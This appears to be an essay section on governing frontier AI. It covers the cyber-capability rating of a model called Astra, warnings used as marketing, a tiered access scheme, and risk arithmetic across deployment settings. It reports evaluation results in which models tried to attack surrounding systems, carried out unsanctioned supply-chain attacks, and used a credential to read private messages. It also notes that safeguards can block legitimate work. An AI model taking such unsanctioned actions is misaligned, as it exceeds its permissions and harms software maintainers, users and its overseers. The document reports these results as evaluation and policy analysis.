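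### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places a model at this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from only a broad goal.

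OpenAI had a few days of test results and some experts' opinions when it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in as a second reason for slowing down, so uncertainty about Astra wasn't the only cause of the delay.

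By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model did much better on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none of the "elite" ones.

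OpenAI was right to act on 7 August, and would have been right even if later tests had shown Astra to be less capable. In that case, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks of work. If OpenAI had carried on as before, criminals might have got working attacks on software that huge numbers of people use, or the model might have attacked someone during training.

The release on 3 September had drawbacks too. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistakenly block legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

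Astra's results also show that a clean result on one test proves little about how a model will behave on others. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI published a different test. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks*, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be correct because the tests tempted the model in different ways.

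Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a broader simulation recorded 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra took a password-like credential and used it to read private messages. Astra's rate of about one warning in 1,600 tasks is less than half of Sol's, but at 10,000 tasks a day it would still mean about six warnings daily.

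In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to selected customers. It avoided an off-limits target in 99.93% of tests without safety instructions and in every test with them. The 3/n rule applies to the second result as well, so the true failure rate could still be above zero.

### Warnings as marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity this way with GPT-2. In 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of the same thing over Mythos Preview, calling it "fear-based marketing" and comparing it to building a bomb and then selling bomb shelters for $100 million. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also quotes him conceding that some of the safety concerns were real. In August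 OpenAI issued a very similar warning about Astra.

The charge that companies issue warnings for publicity is a good reason to give less weight to a warning that nobody else can check. Suppose 1% of new models are dangerous in some way, and a company warns about 90% of the dangerous ones. If it also warns about 60% of the harmless ones for publicity, a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 1% to 1.5%. If it warns about 5% of the harmless ones, the chance rises to 15%.

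However, a company can profit from a true warning, so it helps to look for evidence from people who don't share the profit. AISI watched Mythos Preview complete a simulated attack that no earlier model had finished. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated 81 flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber as high severity, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer confirming that the model had helped to fix flaws for millions of users. At least for these models, the evidence supports the central claim about capability. It doesn't show that the companies chose the right customers or price, which was part of Altman's complaint.

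Suspicion also matters less when the safeguard is cheap. In the example with the $20 million safeguard, 1.5% is still well above 0.22%, as was the original 1%. Suspicion matters much more when a company uses its warning to argue that only it should have the technology, because everyone else could lose an enormous amount.

### A scheme for combining the criteria

Capability, autonomy and scale often point in different directions. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose one way to combine such criteria when deciding who may use a system. They divide AI into three tiers:

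- *AI for Learning* has deliberately limited abilities. Anyone may use it anonymously, and developers may publish its weights.
- *AI for Exploration* is for research and business. The stronger a system is, the more its users have to identify themselves and accept monitoring.
- *Full-Scale Frontier AI* is only for approved organisations, which use it under a recorded agreement. Nobody may publish its weights.

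An independent body would assess each system on four axes: capability, autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. Each axis gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_field, T_purpose and safety)

Autonomy is rated on a separate scale, from 0 for a system that only answers to 4 for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. A system at level 3 works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. Levels 3 and 4 move a system towards the top tier even if its capability alone would put it in the middle.

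Unlike an average, the maximum doesn't let a developer make up for a dangerous ability by scoring well on everything else. But it treats a system that scores 2 on all four axes the same as one that scores 2 on one axis and lower on the rest. Risks often multiply. If a change doubles the number of uses, the failure rate and the damage per failure, expected harm rises eightfold. Toh and Jain themselves write that autonomy multiplies the consequences of a malfunction, and a maximum can't capture that effect.

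The number of users isn't one of the axes either. "Mass communication at scale" counts as a sensitive field, but an assistant that a billion people ask for advice may not fall under it. Toh and Jain acknowledge other weaknesses: tight control of the best systems concentrates power, weights leak, and some developers will publish theirs anyway.

### One model in three settings

Imagine a model that writes and codes well but is not among the most capable. Competent testers have found that it gives no meaningful help with weapons or serious computer attacks. A company considers offering it as a text box for 100 people, as the same text box for a billion people, and as an unattended agent that pays invoices and answers email for one firm.

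In each setting, the developer has run 30,000 realistic tests without a serious failure, such as telling someone to stop a medicine they need or paying the wrong account. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. Suppose each person uses the text box ten times a day, and that people act on one in a hundred seriously wrong replies. The agent does 1,000 tasks a day, and its mistakes take effect at once because nobody reads them first. The most harm compatible with the tests is then

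- for 100 people, 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.001 cases a day, or one in about three years;
- for a billion people, 10 billion × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 10,000 cases a day;
- for the agent, 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 cases a day, or one every ten days.

These are upper limits rather than forecasts. If the average case costs $100 in the text box and $5,000 with the agent, the limits are about $37, $365 million and $180,000 a year.

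| Setting | Treatment | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Text box for 100 people | As an ordinary tool, with a warning about mistakes and the usual liability | Evidence that it can help with a weapon or a serious attack; users who act on replies without reading them critically |
| Text box for a billion people | As a risky product, with monitoring, gradual updates and access for outside researchers | A long study of users that finds a far lower rate of harm would justify lighter duties; signs of slow harm, or hospitals and schools that can't work without it, would justify heavier ones |
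| Unattended agent with access to accounts | As a risky system, with a person approving payments and a limit on what it can reach | Removing its access to money, or making its actions easy to reverse, would justify fewer checks; wider access or many more copies would justify more |

The cost rule leads to different decisions in the three cases. A $20 million monitoring system that prevented nine-tenths of the harm would save up to $328 million a year for a billion people, but it would be far too expensive for 100 people or for the agent. Paying someone $60,000 a year to approve the agent's payments could prevent up to $164,000 in losses if that removed nine-tenths of the harm.

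More testing before release can't show that the billion-user product would cause as few cases as the small one. To show that it would cause no more than one case in three years, the developer would need about 300 billion test runs without a case. Most of the evidence has to come from releasing the product gradually and monitoring what happens to users afterwards.

The agent's average loss looks modest, but it excludes rare, much larger losses, such as those caused when an agent uses its access for something nobody asked for. In the tests where AISI saw unsanctioned actions, the agents had internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets under those conditions. So the firm should decide what the agent can access before working out its exact failure rate.

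Toh and Jain's scheme would put the agent in the top tier, because it acts on the outside world with delegated authority. It would most likely put both text boxes in the middle tier, despite the ten-million-fold difference in use.

If the model could do what Astra can, the text box for 100 people would need the most rethinking, because one of those people might be a criminal who could use a single good answer to attack millions of computers.
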